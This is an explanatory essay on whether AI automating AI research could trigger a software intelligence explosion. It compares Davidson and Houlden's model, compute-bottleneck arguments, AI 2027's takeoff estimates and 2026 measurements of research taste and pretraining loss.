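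Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months. They start with Epoch AI's figure of eight or nine months for training efficiency to double. They shorten this to six months to include improvements made after training, then halve it because they count each doubling of efficiency as two doublings of the number of copies.

With the median speed-up of 8, software doubles about every 11 days. If that pace held for a year, software would double 32 times, which is eight years of software progress at the recent rate of four doublings a year. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so those eight years of software progress equal four years of total AI progress.

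With r_cog at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, but these reductions compound, so if r_cog never fell, infinitely many doublings would fit into 11 months. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by lowering r_cog by an equal amount at every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limits of software. At the median, r_cog falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance to those limits, or about two orders of magnitude, and progress then starts to slow.

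Since all these values are uncertain, they ran many simulations that drew each one from a range:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r_cog | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress left before the limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In 57% of the simulations, at least three years of total AI progress took place within one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. The same amounts of progress took place within four months in 41% and 12% of the simulations, respectively. Davidson and Houlden warn against trusting the exact numbers. They think AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today's and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not reach 30 times without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

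One variant of the model includes the time needed to train each new generation of AI. In it, companies use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, and the results change by no more than two percentage points. Another variant, "gradual boost", starts before ASARA and lets AI's contribution build up over five years. In this variant, the chance of at least three years of progress in one year is 59%, about the same as before, but the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. This is mostly because Davidson and Houlden start the variant with a higher r_cog, 1.7, and more room for improvement. Davidson says the gradual version would be slower if these values were unchanged. Davidson and Houlden say their conclusions hold in both variants, though 32% is well above the 20% that their summary calls "somewhat unlikely".

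Davidson and Houlden consider what six years of such progress could mean for the workforce. At recent rates, that is a millionfold increase in effective compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that this could provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times faster and much more capable. A company with 1,000 researchers would go from 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed to 30 million at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden estimate that each new AI would surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a typical one.

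The company would have to do this on the chips it already had. By the token conversion above, 120 times human speed is about 1,000 tokens a second, five times the limit in Epoch AI's tests. Software might overcome that limit, but the model does not represent it. If the AIs could not run that fast, the company would have to use its gains for more copies or greater ability instead.

### How far software could improve

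The probability of ten years of progress in one year depends heavily on how much software can improve. Davidson and Houlden start by comparing ASARA's training with human learning. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 30 years of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, while they assume that training ASARA takes 10²⁸. Matching human learning would therefore improve training efficiency by about four orders of magnitude. They widen this estimate to a range of two to six.

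They then list ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than people do:

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000× |
| Spending more time on relevant material | 3 to 10× |
| Using better teaching material | 3 to 300× |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100× |
| Combining the traits that make some people more able than others | 3 to 10× |
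| Finding better learning algorithms | 3 to 30× |
| Coordinating better than people can through language | 3 to 10× |

The largest estimate, for training on more data, comes from a rule that language models should have about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ tokens in 30 years, if it processes one a second. If the rule applies to brains, which nobody knows, a smaller system trained on more data could perform as well as the brain with much less training compute.

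Multiplying the gains gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10, because some of the gains may overlap and 14 seems extremely high to them. Adding the distance from ASARA to human learning gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden thought this range was too narrow. He pointed out that the upper estimates multiplied to 14 orders of magnitude, not 12 as the paper originally said. He did not think 14 was so extreme for the limits of what any technology could achieve, and noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson corrected the figure but kept the limit of ten. He replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced,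 whereas this estimate starts from the human brain.

Finnveden also questioned one of the paper's reasons for caution: the largest well-measured gain in training efficiency is about two orders of magnitude, for models at the level of GPT-2. That figure measures how much less compute developers need to reproduce an old ability. The paper's limit concerns how much more ability they can get from a fixed amount of compute, where there may be more room for improvement. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case against a high limit.

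He then reran the simulations with the upper limit raised from ten to 16 orders of magnitude above human learning. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. The forecast of a substantial acceleration therefore holds under either limit, but the low probability of an extreme one depends partly on the limit Davidson and Houlden chose.

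They have little evidence for placing it there. Davidson got many of the estimates by asking knowledgeable people to guess. When a reader asked why better learning algorithms should give a gain of 30 and not 300 or three million, he agreed that this figure was especially ungrounded. He also accepted that a much wider range, with more probability on very dramatic outcomes, would be reasonable.

Davidson and colleagues give a similar central estimate of about 12 orders of magnitude for software. They estimate that better chip designs could add about six more, and that building more chips could add about five using energy captured on Earth. They put the probability of accelerating progress at about 75% if AI improves both software and chip technology, and at about 90% if AI and robots can also build the factories.

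Those gains would take longer to arrive, because manufacturers need many months to produce a new stock of chips and years to build a factory. A company that obtained three times as many existing chips could speed up research sooner. Davidson estimates this would make the later part of the explosion two to three times faster, so ten years of progress might take six months instead of 12. He expects it to add only about a year of progress by the end of the 12 months, because by then r_cog would have fallen below 1.

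## Whether more AI researchers help without more computing power for experiments

An AI company that automates its research gains researchers but no extra chips. Forethought's starting workforce would do 900 times as much thinking each day as the people it replaced, while the chips ran about as many experiments as before. Machine-learning researchers mostly test ideas by training models with them, so sceptics expect the AIs to spend much of their time waiting for results. Each improvement also takes more experiments to find than the last, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would eventually slow down however many researchers it ran.

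Erdil and Barnett (2025) make this case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that if research effort were the only input, a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not. But of the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, both three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter. Researchers have also automated much of their own programming, with code libraries and more recently with language models, and science has not sped up dramatically. Erdil and Barnett then take a figure from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.7. If the elasticity were similar in AI research, they say, the feedback loop would stop before software had become ten times more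 efficient. They admit that this evidence is poor and that they know of no good estimate for AI research itself.

### How low the ceiling could be

With equal weights on labour and compute, and experiment compute fixed at 1, the production function introduced earlier becomes:

speed of research = [½L^ρ + ½]^(1/ρ)

L is labour relative to today's. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so adding labour can speed up research by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). That limit is 2², or 4, at ρ = −0.5 and 2⁵, or 32, at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0, the value used in Forethought's 2025 model, the formula becomes the square root of L and there is no limit.

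| ρ | Elasticity | Speed-up from 900 times the labour | Ceiling | Labour growth at which acceleration ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7× | 4× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8× | 5.7× | 2.3× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 32× | 5.4× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17× | 1,024× | 29× |
| 0 | 1 | 30× | none | none |

The speed-ups leave out the parallelisation penalty. The last column includes it, using Forethought's median values for the penalty (λ = 0.6) and for how quickly research gets harder (β = 0.25), both held constant. At these values, progress accelerates only while a 1% increase in labour adds at least 0.42% to research input. At today's balance it adds 0.5%, but this falls as labour becomes abundant. At ρ = −0.4, close to the manufacturing estimate, it drops below 0.42% once labour has grown 2.3-fold. That agrees with Erdil and Barnett's claim that the loop would end within one order of magnitude.

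The feedback loop therefore weakens long before research reaches its ceiling. If ρ is −0.2, a company that suddenly gets 900 times as much labour does research about ten times faster, but each doubling of its software then takes longer than the last, so the speed-up does not lead to an explosion.

The ceiling also depends on the equal weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2 and from 4 to 2.25 at ρ = −0.5.

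### Ways around a shortage of experiments

Davidson answered the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Several of his replies concern the economic estimates of ρ, which he was told range from −1.2 to −0.15. Economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods are closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, and fast AIs might reorganise research in days. The estimates also consider the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. These points are reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't provide a better one. Speed is also an awkward example for Davidson,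 because a researcher who thinks 30 times faster waits 30 times as long, in subjective time, for the same training run.

His best reply is that research needs experiments, and compute matters only because it runs them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software then increases both the labour and the number of experiments. In Forethought's equations, the ceiling would rise as fast as the software improved. Progress would accelerate whenever λ is greater than β, whatever the elasticity, and Forethought's medians meet that condition (0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β).

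This answers the objection only if experiments on models of a fixed size stay informative. A sceptic can say that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, those using perhaps 1% of a company's compute, and that more efficient algorithms don't let a company run more of these. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. This is good evidence against a strict limit on progress but weaker evidence against a partial one, because companies also hired many more researchers and bought much more experiment compute over that decade, which could have made up for having fewer near-frontier experiments.

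AIs could also get more from each chip by finding bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it once the result is clear, and choosing better experiments. These savings raise the ceiling in proportion, so getting three times as much from each chip-hour raises a ceiling of 4 to 12. But a company can eliminate wasted runs only once. For the ceiling to continue rising, its AIs would have to keep getting better at choosing experiments. Davidson also suggests that they could focus on the kinds of progress that need the least compute, such as better software around a finished model.

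He thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and mainly for that reason he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He based this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, but the height of the ceiling is disputed, and he grants that a sceptic could accept a low one. He also says that values within his range make little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. In the table, however, the two ends of the range already differ threefold in speed at 900 times the labour, and with Forethought's other values only the upper end allows progress to accelerate.

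Davidson tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to directly measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace researchers with chips will buy many more chips per researcher. The elasticity is therefore how strongly the ratio of research compute to staff responds to the ratio of wages to compute prices.

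Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, which would make labour an excellent substitute for compute. When they replaced raw compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing. The two estimates differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive.

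Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption weakens the lower estimate in particular, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments and puts training compute on both sides of the regression. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The baseline is also doubtful, because if it were correct, adding training compute as a control should not have changed the answer. The data cover four companies, with partly guessed wages and headcounts that include non-research staff, and are not good enough to choose between the two estimates.

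Which of the two is right matters a great deal, because Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for progress to explode on fixed hardware depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, λ only has to exceed β. If it is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed β, which is the same condition as Forethought's r_cog being above 1. If it is below 1, research must get easier as software improves. If it did, a constant number of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

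Even an elasticity of substitution of 1 between compute and labour may not be enough for software progress to accelerate without more compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses growth rates from an AI laboratory and gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, leaving a third for labour. This divides the returns to adding researchers by about three, which puts them below 1. Forethought weights compute and labour equally, which only halves the returns.

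### What AI researchers expect

A survey can estimate the speed-up directly, without an elasticity. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the part of AI 2027 that covers progress after AI can do all of a company's coding, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) describe a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who imagined 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. The employees expected AI progress to be between 1.5 and 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of about five. They also estimated separate gains from things like debugging experiments in advance and running smaller ones, which multiplied together to about 14. Since roughly half of AI progress comes from more compute, Kokotajlo and Lifland double these overall figures to get the speed-up in software alone, which is 10 from the direct estimates and 28 from the itemised ones.

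The gap probably arises because the gains overlap. A company that has already fixed its faulty experiments saves less by stopping bad ones early. Respondents had to assume that compute would keep growing at its recent rate, so the question did not cover research on fixed hardware.

A separate estimate by Kokotajlo and Lifland starts from how much researchers would slow down with less compute. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they judged that work at the leading companies needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. A researcher sped up 30 times with the same total compute has a thirtieth as much per hour of thought, so progress is 30 × 0.22, or about seven times faster. They guess that having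 30 times as many researchers would add another factor of three, for a total speedup of about 21 times.

The result depends heavily on the lowered figure. Extrapolating from the poll's median of 60% would double the final speed-up to about 42, while using the most pessimistic of the six answers, 20%, would reduce it to about eight. The same six people thought that ten times as much compute would make them only 1.18 times faster. If the elasticity were 1, a tenfold increase in compute should help about as much as a tenfold cut hurts, which here would mean a speed-up of about 1.7. The answers suggest that losing compute hurts more than gaining it helps, as one would expect from a bottleneck, but six answers are very little evidence.

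### The case for a faster takeoff

AI 2027 forecasts a much larger effect once AIs are better than the best human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied separate guesses for everything such AIs might improve, and got a speed-up of 417. They thought this was too high and adopted 25 instead, after two other methods, both based on surveys, gave 26 and 24. One of the survey-based methods starts with the 21 above, multiplies it by 2.5 because every copy would be as good as the company's best researcher, and then reduces the result because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

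Their forecast speed-up rises to 250 times for AIs vastly better than any human researcher and to 2,000 times for superintelligence. These figures depend on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn the right things from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with 3.25 times coming from taste. They place the AIs vastly better than any human two more gaps of this size above the best human. Two gaps multiply the speed-up by 3.25 squared, or about ten, which takes it from 25 to 250. Nobody has observed a researcher at that level, so the tenfold gain is an extrapolation from differences among people.

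The critique *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that, without help from AI or more compute, the forecast's median times from superhuman coding to superintelligence add up to well over a century, and these multipliers shorten that to about a year. Amdahl's law holds that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so progress can speed up even if experiments take as long as before.

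AI 2027 also expects much higher returns to research than Forethought does, about 4 compared with 1.2, because it gives more weight to new abilities that older methods could not have reached with any amount of compute. At ρ = −0.2, returns that start at 4 would let labour grow about 17,000-fold before acceleration ended, compared with 5.4-fold for returns that start at 1.2. At ρ = −0.4, the limit would be about 130-fold, which the first 900-fold increase would already have passed. AI 2027's forecast of an explosion therefore needs either high returns and a mild bottleneck, or taste that keeps improving enough to raise the limit.

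The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, built the second possibility into a new model at the end of 2025. The model calculates research effort by multiplying the number of experiments a company can run by its research taste, and AI taste improves as effective compute grows. Better taste improves software, which increases effective compute and improves taste again. With a fixed supply of chips, this loop can accelerate by itself if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

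### Measurements from 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of research taste directly. The AI being tested designs experiments and interprets the results on eight AI research tasks, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The standard for each task is the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts who worked under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

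The result supports Davidson's reply about choosing better experiments. If the advantage carried over to a whole company, it would raise a ceiling of 4 to about 9, and further doublings would keep raising it. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that taste alone could drive an explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

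But the tasks give quick, easily checked feedback, and a single chip is too little to test whether findings from small experiments hold in the largest training runs, where the sceptics expect the bottleneck. Recent models reach a good result much sooner, but their final scores are improving no faster than before. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

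TasteVal gives the AI a research problem, so it does not test whether the AI can choose a good one. That skill is hard to measure because even experienced researchers disagree about which projects are worth doing. TASTE is a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with its choices 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

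People working with AI are already getting faster at some research. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned researchers one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study compares two AIs on one task and doesn't vary the computing power, so it provides little evidence about whether computing power is a bottleneck. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes a separate METR assessment, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on fixed compute.

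In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. But the loss depends on compute as well as software, and the trend alone does not show how much of the faster decline came from AI researchers and how much from human ones.

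gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no AI researchers. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had solved its problems, it could apply those saved-up human discoveries and use computing power it had not previously been able to exploit. gw doesn't claim this is certainly right, only that other explanations should have to beat it. Pretraining loss also leaves out later reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, so it would miss any acceleration in the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.
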